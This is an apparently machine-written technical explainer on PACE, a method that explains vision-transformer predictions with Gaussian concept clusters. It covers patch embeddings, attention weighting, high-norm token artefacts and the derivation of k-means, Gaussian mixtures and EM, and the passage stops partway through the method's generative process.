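# Explaining a vision transformer with visual concepts learned as cluster centres and covariances

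## What is explained, and what the explanation consists of

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small squares, computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each square, and predicts a label such as "police van". The vectors encode information about each part of the image, but people cannot interpret them directly. One family of explanation methods groups the vectors from a whole training set into clusters and treats each cluster as a visual concept that many images share. To explain a prediction, these methods show which concepts the image's squares belong to. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) introduced PACE (Probabilistic Concept Explainers), the most fully developed method of this kind. PACE describes each concept by a centre (where its vectors lie) and a covariance (how they spread).

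### From pixels to a label

The transformer was originally designed for sequences of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of length $d$. In ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper and the one on which Wang and colleagues tested PACE, $d$ is also 768. These vectors don't record where each patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned position vector to each one.

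The model adds one more vector at the front of the sequence, the CLS token (for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image and doesn't represent any patch. This brings the sequence to 197 positions, which is also the number of patches per image that Wang and colleagues list for their datasets.

In ViT-Base, the 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the first step, self-attention, the network compares each position with all the positions in the sequence and computes a set of weights that sum to 1. It uses these weights to average the vectors (after a learned transformation) and adds the result to the vector already at that position. ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own weights. In the second step, a small two-layer network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for each class from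 the CLS vector, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues use the term "patch embedding" for the vectors that enter the first layer. In PACE it means the vector that the transformer produces for a patch, written $e_{mj}$ for patch $j$ of image $m$, which also contains information from the rest of the image. A green square in a flower bed and a green square on a car door may have nearly the same pixels but quite different embeddings, so clusters of embeddings can be more interesting than clusters of colours. However, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image rely on a fixed match between places in the image and places in the network, and that this match is looser in vision transformers. A method that displays the pixels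 of patch $j$ to illustrate $e_{mj}$ assumes that the vector still mostly represents that patch, which may not be true.

The classifier takes only the CLS vector as input, so it never receives the patch vectors output by the last layer. Any explanation in terms of patches therefore needs some further link to the label. PACE takes part of that link from the attention weight $a_{mj}$, which measures how much the CLS token draws on patch $j$ in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

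### Heat maps and concepts

Before concept methods, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the score for a class responds to it. A heat map shows which parts of a single picture affected the score, but not which features in those parts mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs, one of which has brighter ears on its map. To learn how much ears matter to the class "cat", a user would have to go through the maps one by one. People also read into heat maps what they expect to find. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which subjects who saw identical explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions.

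A concept explanation groups similar pieces from many images and reports what kind of thing they show. Using this approach, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" in a widely used classifier was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A heat map might well have highlighted the same region in any one photograph, but grouping is needed to show that the region is repeatedly a jersey. The finding also required a score for how much each group affects the prediction, because clusters alone show what is in the images, and the model may not use all of it.

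Researchers in this field don't agree on what a "concept" is. Lee and colleagues report that some mean anything that has a name in ordinary language, while others mean a meaningful region of an image. Ghorbani and colleagues listed properties instead of giving a definition: examples of a concept should mean something on their own, look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts, and matter for the prediction. In PACE, a concept is one cluster of patch embeddings. A person who looks at the patches afterwards supplies a name such as "purple petal", and some clusters may be hard to name.

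PACE is a post-hoc method, which means that it explains a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, engineers train one layer so that each unit stands for a named concept, and the model computes the label from those units, so the explanation is part of the computation. But somebody has to label the concepts, and the units can also encode other information that helps accuracy, a fault known as concept leakage. Kim and colleagues add that replacing a model that already works well may be costly. With a post-hoc method, researchers have to show that the explanation matches what the model does, because the method's construction doesn't guarantee it. PACE also needs access to the model's internal vectors and attention weights, so it can't explain a model that is available only through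 an interface that returns labels.

### A centre and a covariance

Picture the embeddings of one concept as a cloud of points in a space of $d$ dimensions. The concept centre $\mu_k$ is the mean of the cloud. The covariance $\Sigma_k$ is a $d$ by $d$ matrix that records its shape: the diagonal entries give the variance along each coordinate, and the other entries tell whether two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. A multivariate Gaussian is the familiar bell curve extended to such a cloud. Its density at a point $e$ is

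$$\mathcal{N}(e \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(e-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(e-\mu_k)\right].$$

Without its factor of −½, the exponent is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre measured in units of the cloud's spread. In two dimensions, all points at the same Mahalanobis distance lie on an ellipse that is longer in the directions where the cloud is more spread out. If the covariance is the identity matrix, the ellipse is a circle and the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance.

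An invented example shows the effect of the covariances. Concept A has its centre at (0, 0), with variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Concept B has its centre at (5, 0), with variance 1 in both directions. A patch at (3, 0) is 3 units from A's centre and 2 from B's, so a method that looks for the nearest centre picks B. Mahalanobis distance favours A, because A's horizontal standard deviation is 3, which puts the patch one standard deviation from A's centre and two from B's. A patch at (0, 3) is also 3 units from A's centre, but A's vertical standard deviation is only 1, so its Mahalanobis distance from A is 3 and it looks like an outlier.

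The fraction in front of the exponential also matters. It shrinks as the determinant $|\Sigma_k|$ grows, because a wider cloud spreads its probability more thinly. At (3, 0) the density is about 0.032 for A and 0.022 for B. If the two concepts are equally common, the patch belongs to A with probability 0.60, whereas the exponential alone would have given 0.82.

Covariance adds three things to a centre (width, direction and graded membership where clusters overlap), and there is some evidence that real concepts need them. Lee and colleagues cite work on larger object detectors in which concepts spread out at different densities, overlap, and even split into separate sub-concepts. They conclude that single points are too simple, and suggest Gaussian mixtures as one direction for research. A single Gaussian can represent the spread and overlap, but it has only one peak, so it cannot represent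 a concept that has split in two. The method must either represent such a concept as two concepts or stretch one Gaussian across the gap.

With $d = 768$, each concept's centre has 768 parameters and its full covariance has 295,296, counting symmetric entries only once. A hundred concepts therefore need nearly 30 million parameters.

### What comes out

Wang and colleagues learn the concepts once, on training images, and keep them fixed when explaining new images. The explanation has three levels.

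- For the dataset there are $K$ pairs $(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, one per concept. Wang and colleagues set $K$ to 100 in their tests.
- For each image there is an image-level concept vector $\theta_m$, which gives the share of each concept in image $m$. Its $K$ entries sum to 1.
- For each patch there is a patch assignment $\phi_{mj}$, the probabilities that patch $j$ of image $m$ belongs to each of the $K$ concepts. These also sum to 1.

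A patch's assignment comes from comparing its embedding with all the centres and covariances, and the image's vector is roughly the average of its patch assignments, weighted by attention.

An example from the Flower dataset, a collection of photographs in 102 classes, shows how a person would read such an explanation. The input is a picture of a purple pincushion flower against a green background. Its $\theta_m$ puts most weight on two concepts, which the authors describe as green stem and leaves (Concept 1) and purple petal (Concept 3). At the patch level, a patch near the top of the picture is assigned to Concept 1 and one in the middle to Concept 3. To show what each concept is, the authors print the five patches from across the dataset whose embeddings lie closest to its centre. For Concept 3, these are petals of other pincushion flowers. The explanation is therefore that the model represents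 the middle of the picture as similar to these petals and the top as similar to the stems shown for Concept 1.

This is one picture that the authors chose, and its two concepts differ in colour as well as in kind. We therefore cannot tell from it whether Concept 3 stands for petals or for purple, although the nearest patches come from the same sort of flower, which suggests something narrower than colour. The patches closest to a centre are the most typical, so a reader sees $\mu_k$ and hardly anything of $\Sigma_k$. A concept whose outer patches had little in common would look just as convincing. To make the patches easier to see in these figures, Wang and colleagues also merge them two by two and average the four assignments, so each printed square covers 32 by 32 pixels.

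On a dataset of bird photographs, the leading concepts for the black-footed albatross were brown feather, long wing and ocean background. The ocean background concept is useful to know about because a classifier that relies on the sea may fail on an albatross photographed on land. However, the presence of the concept does not establish whether this classifier relies on it.

### Where the method comes from

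PACE combines work on concepts inside image classifiers with work on topics in text. The work on image classifiers starts with TCAV, in which Kim and colleagues represent a concept as a direction. A user collects pictures of striped things, for example, and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of internal vectors, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept "striped". The method then shifts the vectors of zebra images slightly along that direction and counts how often the score for "zebra" goes up. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts with consistent results.

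TCAV can test only concepts that someone has specified in advance. Ghorbani and colleagues removed that restriction with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE takes the images of one class, cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, resizes every segment and passes it through the network. It then groups the resulting vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to its nearest centre, and discards the outliers. In a test, 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's clusters and 97 per cent with concepts that humans had labelled, so the clusters at least look coherent to people. However, ACE finds clusters separately for each class and represents each concept by a centre, without a covariance. A vision transformer makes the cutting and resizing unnecessary because it already computes a vector for every patch.

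The other, older line of work is topic modelling, which describes statistically how a collection of documents might have come about. The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. The imagined process first draws the document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that sum to 1. For every word, it then draws a topic from those shares and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics from the words. If images replace documents, patches replace words and concepts replace topics, the shares become $\theta_m$. Unlike in k-means, all patches of an image draw on the same shares, so an ambiguous patch is more likely to be assigned to concepts that the rest of the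 image contains.

Researchers had already applied LDA to images by turning image features into a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", as *Spectral Learning for Supervised Topic Models* (2016) mentions. Embeddings have no such vocabulary because they are continuous, and two patches almost never have exactly the same one. Das, Zaheer and Dyer (2015) solved the corresponding problem for text in *Gaussian LDA for Topic Models with Word Embeddings*. They replaced each topic's list of word probabilities with a Gaussian over word embeddings, with its own mean and covariance, which let the model assign words it had never seen to topics. They credit an earlier group with the same model for audio recordings.

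In Gaussian LDA a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but a transformer gives the word a different embedding in each context, along with an attention weight. *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adapts Gaussian LDA to these embeddings and weights in VALC, a method for explaining language models such as BERT. VALC treats attention as a fractional word count, so a word with a high weight counts as several. Its three levels are the dataset, the document and the word, and PACE applies the design to images.

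PACE adds two steps to the imagined process. The first draws the model's predicted label from the average of the patch assignments, as the model in *Supervised Topic Models* (2010) draws a document's rating or category from its average topic assignment. The second takes two images and draws a yes or no for whether they are versions of the same picture. This step resembles Chang and Blei's relational topic model, which *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) describes as making links between documents depend on how similar their content is. Wang and colleagues themselves trace the step to contrastive learning, which trains image networks to give similar vectors to altered copies of one picture.

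## Preparing the patch embeddings and their weights

PACE takes a table with one row per patch. Each row holds an embedding of 768 numbers and an attention weight. Before clustering, the user has to choose which layer supplies the embeddings, which tokens to leave out, how to scale the numbers and how to weight each row. These choices limit what a concept can mean, and mistakes in them are hard to see in the finished explanation.

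### Which layer

Take a ViT-Base classifier that uses only the CLS vector. Let $c$ be the CLS vector and $x_j$ the vector at patch $j$ as they enter the twelfth and last layer. Leaving out the normalisation steps, one attention head changes the CLS vector to

$$c' = c + W_O\Big(a_0 W_V c + \sum_{j=1}^{196} a_j W_V x_j\Big),$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, $a_0$ is the weight that the CLS token gives to itself, and all 197 weights sum to 1. (With 12 heads, the layer adds 12 such terms.) The rest of the layer and the classifier then use $c'$ alone.

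The vectors $x_j$ affect the scores both through the sum and through the weights, because the head computes the weights $a_j$ by comparing $c$ with each $x_j$. The last layer also computes a new vector $x_j'$ for each patch, but the scores do not depend on it, so the derivative of every class score with respect to $x_j'$ is zero.

For example, suppose each vector is a single number and both matrices equal 1, with $c = 0$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$. If the weights are 0.2 for the CLS token, 0.5 for patch 1 and 0.3 for patch 2, then $c' = 0.7$. If the score is three times $c'$, it is 2.1. Setting patch 1 to zero before the layer, with the weights held fixed, gives $c' = -0.3$ and a score of −0.9. Setting it to zero after the layer leaves the score at 2.1. One can run the same check on a real model by overwriting the patch vectors at the chosen point, finishing the computation and comparing the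 scores. If the scores don't change, the vectors come from too late in the network.

Wang and colleagues specify that PACE's attention weights come from the last layer, but they don't say which layer supplies the embeddings. If the classifier doesn't use the last layer's patch outputs, the vectors entering that layer are the better choice. The network computed each $a_{mj}$ from the patch vector that entered the layer, so the weights match those vectors rather than the outputs. Many readers will assume the embeddings are the final outputs, but the concepts would then describe vectors that the classifier never uses. The outputs may still form sensible clusters, because each one is the incoming vector plus an update.

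Even there, the path may carry little, because the CLS vector has already collected information from the patches in 11 earlier layers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using a method that splits embeddings into named concepts. In a case study on ViT-Base, the researchers removed concepts from the patch vectors entering the last layer and then ran the rest of the model. The deletion score, which is high when removing concepts harms the prediction, was 0.02. The same method had scored 0.90 on a convolutional network, an older design whose classifier averages over all image positions. They warn that the two scores aren't comparable, because the transformer's CLS vector was still intact. The same caution should apply to their better results. When they rebuilt the patch vectors from concepts, the model kept its prediction 98 per cent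 of the time, but with an intact CLS vector a poor reconstruction might have done nearly as well.

If the patch embeddings come from an earlier layer, more of the prediction still depends on them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, found signs of this in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary. In deeper layers, the CLS token used more of the dictionary and the patches used less. They interpret this as information moving from the patches to the CLS token. However, using an earlier layer puts more computation between a concept and the label, and the last layer's attention weights no longer apply to the vectors being clustered.

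Some transformers have no CLS token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (registers are extra tokens, explained below), included two of these, Swin and PVT, whose classifiers take the mean of the final patch vectors. If $w_n$ holds the classifier's coefficients for class $n$, the score is

$$w_n^T\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_n^T e_j,$$

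plus a constant, so every output vector makes an exact, separate contribution. Here the final output is the right place to look. But there is no CLS attention to use as a weight, so although Wang and colleagues describe PACE as compatible with any transformer variant, it would need other weights for these models. Equal weights would match the averaging.

### Which tokens

Wang and colleagues list 197 patches per image, which presumably includes the CLS token. This may only be the sequence length, since their figures show patches merged on a square grid, which is possible with 196 patches but not 197. If the CLS vectors were included in the clustering, they could seriously degrade the clusters.

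The Flower training set has 7,169 images, so it would supply 7,169 CLS vectors among about 1.4 million in total. With 100 concepts, the average concept would hold about 14,000 vectors, so there are enough CLS vectors to fill half of one. Joseph and colleagues note that CLS and patch vectors have distinct statistical properties, and they provide separate dictionaries for the two, so a clustering method would probably separate them too. The resulting CLS concept would have no pixels to display. Worse, the model computes its label from the CLS vectors, so a cluster of them from a few classes would predict the label well without explaining anything about the picture. Dropping the CLS token before clustering and rescaling the other 196 weights avoids both problems.

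Some patches cause similar trouble but are harder to spot. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They found that about 2 per cent of its output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens (a vector's norm is its length) occurred mostly at patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what these tokens encode, the researchers trained simple linear models on single vectors.

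| Linear model's task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patch's position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Rebuild its pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Classify the flower (% correct) | 59.5 | 99.6 |
| Classify the car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Classify the bird (% correct) | 18.6 | 84.9 |

So a high-norm vector contains little information about its own patch and a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their positions to store global information.

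If 2 per cent of the patch vectors are ten times as long as the others, they account for two thirds of the total squared length (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98 × 1), so they will strongly influence any clustering method that minimises squared distances. They may get a concept of their own, displayed as patches of sky, wall and blurred grass. A reader would call it "plain background", although the vectors encode what the whole picture shows. PACE's three real-image tests use pictures of flowers, cars and birds, so a concept like this could make an explanation look very faithful to the label. Alternatively, the long vectors may join an ordinary concept and stretch it. In one dimension, moving 2 per cent of a cloud with variance 1 to a distance of 10 raises its variance to about 3.

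Whether ViT-Base has the problem depends on how it was trained. In DINOv2, only the three largest sizes showed high-norm tokens, but Darcet and colleagues also saw outliers in Base-sized models trained with labels (DeiT-III) and with captions (OpenCLIP). Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that small models can have them, including one smaller than Base, although the original DINO had none. In the large version of DINOv2, they also found patches that received very high attention even though their vectors had normal length. This corrected the account by Darcet and colleagues, who had treated patches with extreme attention weights and patches with extreme lengths as the same. Because PACE takes both embeddings and attention from the model, a user has to check vector lengths and attention weights separately.

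Darcet and colleagues' own remedy was to retrain the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which take over the storage and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, stayed level or rose slightly. With DINOv2, the score of a method that finds objects from patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset, but with OpenCLIP the method got slightly worse. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

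Retraining defeats the purpose of a post-hoc explanation, because the explanation is then of a different model. Editing neurons changes the model less, but the user still has to confirm that the predictions haven't changed. The least intrusive option is to leave the model alone, exclude the high-norm patches from clustering and report how many there were. This requires a threshold, which Darcet and colleagues picked by hand from a histogram with two clear humps. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead took the 2 per cent of patches with the highest norms in each model. That rule flags 2 per cent even in a model with no outliers, so it is better to look at the histogram first.

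### Whether a patch's vector describes the patch

Even with the artefacts left out, an ordinary patch's vector can represent more than the patch itself. Self-attention mixes in content from elsewhere in the image, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain a good deal of information about the bird beside it.

In the position test, the linear model predicted the exact position of ordinary DINOv2 patches only 41.7 per cent of the time, but its average error was 0.79, less than the width of one patch. This is somewhat reassuring, because the vectors evidently still encode roughly where their patches are. However, DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the content of hidden patches, which encourages its vectors to keep local information. A ViT-Base trained only to predict labels from the CLS vector lacks this objective, so its patch vectors may be less local.

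The case study by Akash and colleagues is more worrying. In their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, a language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To find where a phrase applies, the method draws a small red circle at each position of a grid over the image, and CLIP scores how well the marked image fits the phrase. The method then holds these scores fixed and learns one vector per phrase, so that the scores times the vectors reproduce the embeddings of the model being explained as closely as possible. For a new image, it works backwards from the embeddings to a map of where each phrase applies.

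On convolutional networks, the maps highlighted the right regions. "Maple neck" marked the neck of an electric guitar in picture after picture. On ViT-Base, most of the maps were misplaced. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded", for a crocodile, highlighted the rock and water around the animal. Maps for phrases about colour or texture were more accurate, and "yellow peel" stayed on the banana. Akash and colleagues conclude that this kind of decomposition does not readily transfer to transformers.

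The evidence against PACE is limited to maps for four classes, without a numerical measure of how well they fit the named parts. Some of the phrases, such as "cold-blooded" for a crocodile, would be hard to locate in any model because they don't describe a particular part. The arithmetic may also have contributed to the result, since the scores and learned vectors are both non-negative and their product can't contain negative numbers. This suits many convolutional networks, which set negative activations to zero, but transformer embeddings contain many negative entries. Gaussian clusters don't have this restriction, but Akash and colleagues didn't test them.

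Still, it is striking that colour and texture survived while parts did not. Several of PACE's published concepts describe colour or texture, such as purple petal, brown feather and ocean background. Others are parts, such as an orange beak or a car's front light, and for those the displayed patches are the only evidence that the vectors describe what the patches show. A direct check is to keep the pixels of one patch, replace the rest of the image, and see whether the patch stays in its concept. If it doesn't, the concept depends on the rest of the image as well as the patch.

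### Scaling the vectors

Wang and colleagues mention no rescaling of the embeddings before they fit PACE. For Gaussian concepts with full covariances, many common adjustments turn out to make no difference. Suppose that a user multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$. The centres become $A\mu_k$, the covariances become $A\Sigma_kA^T$, and

$$(Ae-A\mu_k)^T(A\Sigma_kA^T)^{-1}(Ae-A\mu_k) = (e-\mu_k)^T\Sigma_k^{-1}(e-\mu_k).$$

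If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the embeddings, and the concepts' centres and covariances are transformed to match, the Mahalanobis distances stay the same. Every covariance determinant is multiplied by $|A|^2$, which cancels when the concepts compete for a patch. Rescaling or rotating the coordinates therefore doesn't change which concept fits best. This is no longer true if the user restricts the covariances to be diagonal or uses Euclidean distance instead.

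Centring, which means subtracting the mean of all embeddings, is just as harmless, because it shifts every centre by the same amount and leaves the covariances unchanged. But it matters a lot for methods that compare angles. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, centre CLIP's embeddings for a related reason. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, and comparisons between them would otherwise reflect that gap. Subtracting each image's own mean does change the covariances, because it removes whatever the patches of an image have in common, including much of the difference between one image and another.

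Length normalisation divides each vector by its length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1. This tames the high-norm tokens, but it flattens every cloud. If a small cloud has its centre at distance $r$ in direction $u$, its new covariance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r^2}\,(I-uu^T)\,\Sigma_k\,(I-uu^T),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $I - uu^T$ removes the component along $u$. With $r = 10$, $u$ horizontal, and variances of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, the result is 0 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. A covariance with zero variance in some direction has no inverse, and the Gaussian density breaks down. On real data the variance along $u$ is tiny instead of zero, which can make the density enormous for no good reason. The usual repair is to add a small constant to the diagonal.

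There is a case for instead normalising the patch vectors the way the model does. In the standard vision transformer, each layer first shifts and rescales every vector so that its 768 entries have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. A patch vector that is ten times as long as another but points the same way therefore has practically the same effect on attention in that layer. Clustering the normalised vectors would bring the concepts closer to what the last layer uses. But fixing the mean makes each entry a linear function of the others, so a full covariance is again singular, and the user must drop one dimension or add the small constant.

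Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most and keeps only the first few. The rotation is harmless, for the reason given above, but dropping directions changes the result. It also leaves far less to estimate, since a covariance in 50 dimensions has 1,275 separate entries instead of 295,296. However, the directions with the most variance need not be those that separate the concepts. Suppose two equally common concepts are centred at (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with variance 9 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, so that they barely overlap. Over both together, the variance is 9 horizontally and 1.01 vertically, so PCA with one dimension keeps the horizontal one, and the two concepts become identical. High-norm tokens make this worse by pulling the first directions towards themselves. In presenting VALC, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier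 topic models for reducing dimensions before clustering, because the lost information can make the interpretation unfaithful. The objection is fair, but a user who can't estimate a full covariance reliably may still prefer to lose some directions.

### How much each patch counts

VALC's fractional counts, or virtual counts, work as exponents. The likelihood of an embedding is its Gaussian density raised to the power $w_{mj}$, the virtual count of item $j$, so a count of 0.5 halves its contribution to the log-likelihood. VALC offers three ways to set the count:

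- identical weights, $w_{mj} = 1$;
- attention with a fixed length, $w_{mj} = J'a_{mj}$, where $J'$ is the same for every document;
- attention with a variable length, $w_{mj} = J_m a_{mj}/\sum_i a_{mi}$, where $J_m$ is the document's true length.

The last formula exists because short texts get filler tokens to bring them up to a standard length. The fillers take some of the attention, so the weights on the real words don't sum to 1. Images need no filler, but the CLS token's weight on itself has the same effect. Here is an invented image of four patches in which the CLS token keeps 0.2 for itself:

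| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed length ($J' = 4$) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Variable length | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

With the fixed length, an image whose CLS token attends mostly to itself has less total weight in the dataset. The variable length gives every image the same total weight.

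Wang and colleagues describe PACE's counts in two ways. In the text, a patch with $a_{mj} = 0.2$ counts as $0.2J$ patches, which is the fixed-length scheme. In the equations that fit the model, the weight is just $a_{mj}$. With 197 positions, the average count is 1 in the first version and about 0.005 in the second. The factor $J$ cancels out of the centres and covariances, but omitting it makes the patch assignments much less decisive and gives the prior more influence. Anyone implementing PACE therefore has to choose between the two versions.

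One argument for using attention to set the counts is that $a_j$ is the coefficient on patch $j$ in the formula for $c'$. A patch with zero weight in every head therefore adds nothing to the CLS vector in that layer. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, add that an explanation should use mechanisms known to be central to the model. Attention also keeps small features from being lost. A beak that covers two patches makes up 1 per cent of the image if all patches are weighted equally, but it could have a fifth of the attention.

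But a patch's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value, so the weight alone doesn't determine it. In the toy case above, patch 1 contributed 0.5 × 2 = 1 and patch 2 contributed 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. If patch 1's value had been 0.1, it would have contributed only 0.05, less in size than patch 2, even though its attention weight would still have been the highest. The weight also has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. Averaging over heads ignores that some heads may affect the score much more than others. The weights also cover only a single layer, and the deletion result from ViT-Base suggests that the CLS token has already gathered most of the information it uses by then. Finally, the artefacts can give a blank piece of background the highest count in the image.

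Eggen and colleagues concluded from tests on language and vision models that attention is useful inside other explanation methods. They accept that attention weights don't directly determine a model's output, and they cite a proof that the weights cannot be Shapley values, the only way of dividing a total among contributors that satisfies a standard set of fairness conditions. They multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the weight changed, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. This fixes several of the faults just listed, so their result supports attention combined with gradients much more than it supports the single-layer average in PACE.

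The choice also depends on what the concepts are for. Identical counts produce concepts that describe what the images contain, as the model encodes it. Attention counts shift the concepts towards the patches that the CLS token attends to in the final layer. Wang and colleagues don't report PACE's scores with identical counts, so their results don't show how much the attention weights help. A user can find out by fitting the concepts both ways and comparing them. Any concept that appears only with attention counts is worth examining, first to see whether its patches are plain background.

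## Learning the concept centres and covariances

PACE learns its concepts by repeating two steps. It calculates how strongly each patch belongs to each concept, then recomputes each concept's centre and covariance from its patches. Two older clustering methods, k-means and the Gaussian mixture, use simpler forms of this loop.

### Centres only

Given $n$ vectors and a number $K$, k-means looks for the $K$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre:

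$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k \lVert e_i-\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

The algorithm starts from initial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until no vector changes cluster. Suppose four patches have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 4 and 5, and the centres start at 0 and 1. In the first round, the first centre gets only the patch at 0 and the second gets the other three, so the centres move to 0 and 3.33. The patch at 1 is now closer to the first centre, so the second round groups 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, and the centres move to 0.5 and 4.5. No patch changes cluster after that, so the algorithm stops.

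Neither step can increase the total squared distance, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors, so k-means always stops, but it may stop at a bad division. For example, if the points are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1) and the centres start at (2, 0) and (2, 1), each centre is already the mean of its nearest points, so nothing moves and the total stays at 16. Grouping the points into a left pair and a right pair would give a total of 1.

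K-means assigns a patch at 2.6 to the right-hand cluster just as fully as a patch at 4.5. It also ignores how spread out each cluster is, so it puts the boundary between a tight cluster and a loose one halfway between their centres.

### Adding covariances

A Gaussian mixture describes the embeddings as draws from $K$ bell curves, where concept $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of all patches:

$$p(e)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(e\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

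The usual way to fit it is expectation-maximisation (EM). The expectation step computes the probability that patch $i$ came from concept $k$,

$$\phi_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(e_i\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(e_i\mid\mu_l,\Sigma_l)},$$

and the maximisation step recomputes the centres, covariances and shares, counting patch $i$ as a fraction $\phi_{ik}$ of a patch for concept $k$.

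Learning starts from the k-means result for the four patches, with centres at 0.5 and 4.5, equal shares and a variance of 4 for both concepts. The patches' probabilities of belonging to the left concept are 0.92, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.08. With a variance of 1, the patch at 1 would belong to the left concept with probability 0.998 instead of 0.82. As the common variance shrinks towards zero, the assignments become all or nothing, as in k-means.

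EM works because of an inequality. For any probabilities $q_k$ that sum to 1,

$$\log p(e)\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k\log\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(e\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{q_k},$$

and the two sides are equal when $q_k$ is the assignment from the expectation step. That step therefore raises the bound until it touches the log-likelihood, and the maximisation step then raises the bound further by changing the concepts. The log-likelihood can't fall from one round to the next, but like k-means the procedure can end at a poor local optimum.

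### Separate proportions for each image

A Gaussian mixture uses the same proportions $\pi_k$ for every image, but PACE gives each image its own, as LDA does for documents. Wang and colleagues describe the imagined process that produces the data as follows.

1. For image $m$, draw the image-level concept vector $\theta_m$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Do the same for an altered copy of the image.
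2. For each patch $j$, draw a single concept $z_{mj}$ according to the proportions in $\theta_m$.
3. Draw the patch embedding $e_{mj}$ from that concept's Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\mu_{z_{mj}},\Sigma_{z_{mj}})$, and do so $J a_{mj}$ times, where $J$ is the number of patches.
4. Draw the two outcomes that PACE adds to the topic model: the predicted label, and whether two images are versions of the same picture.

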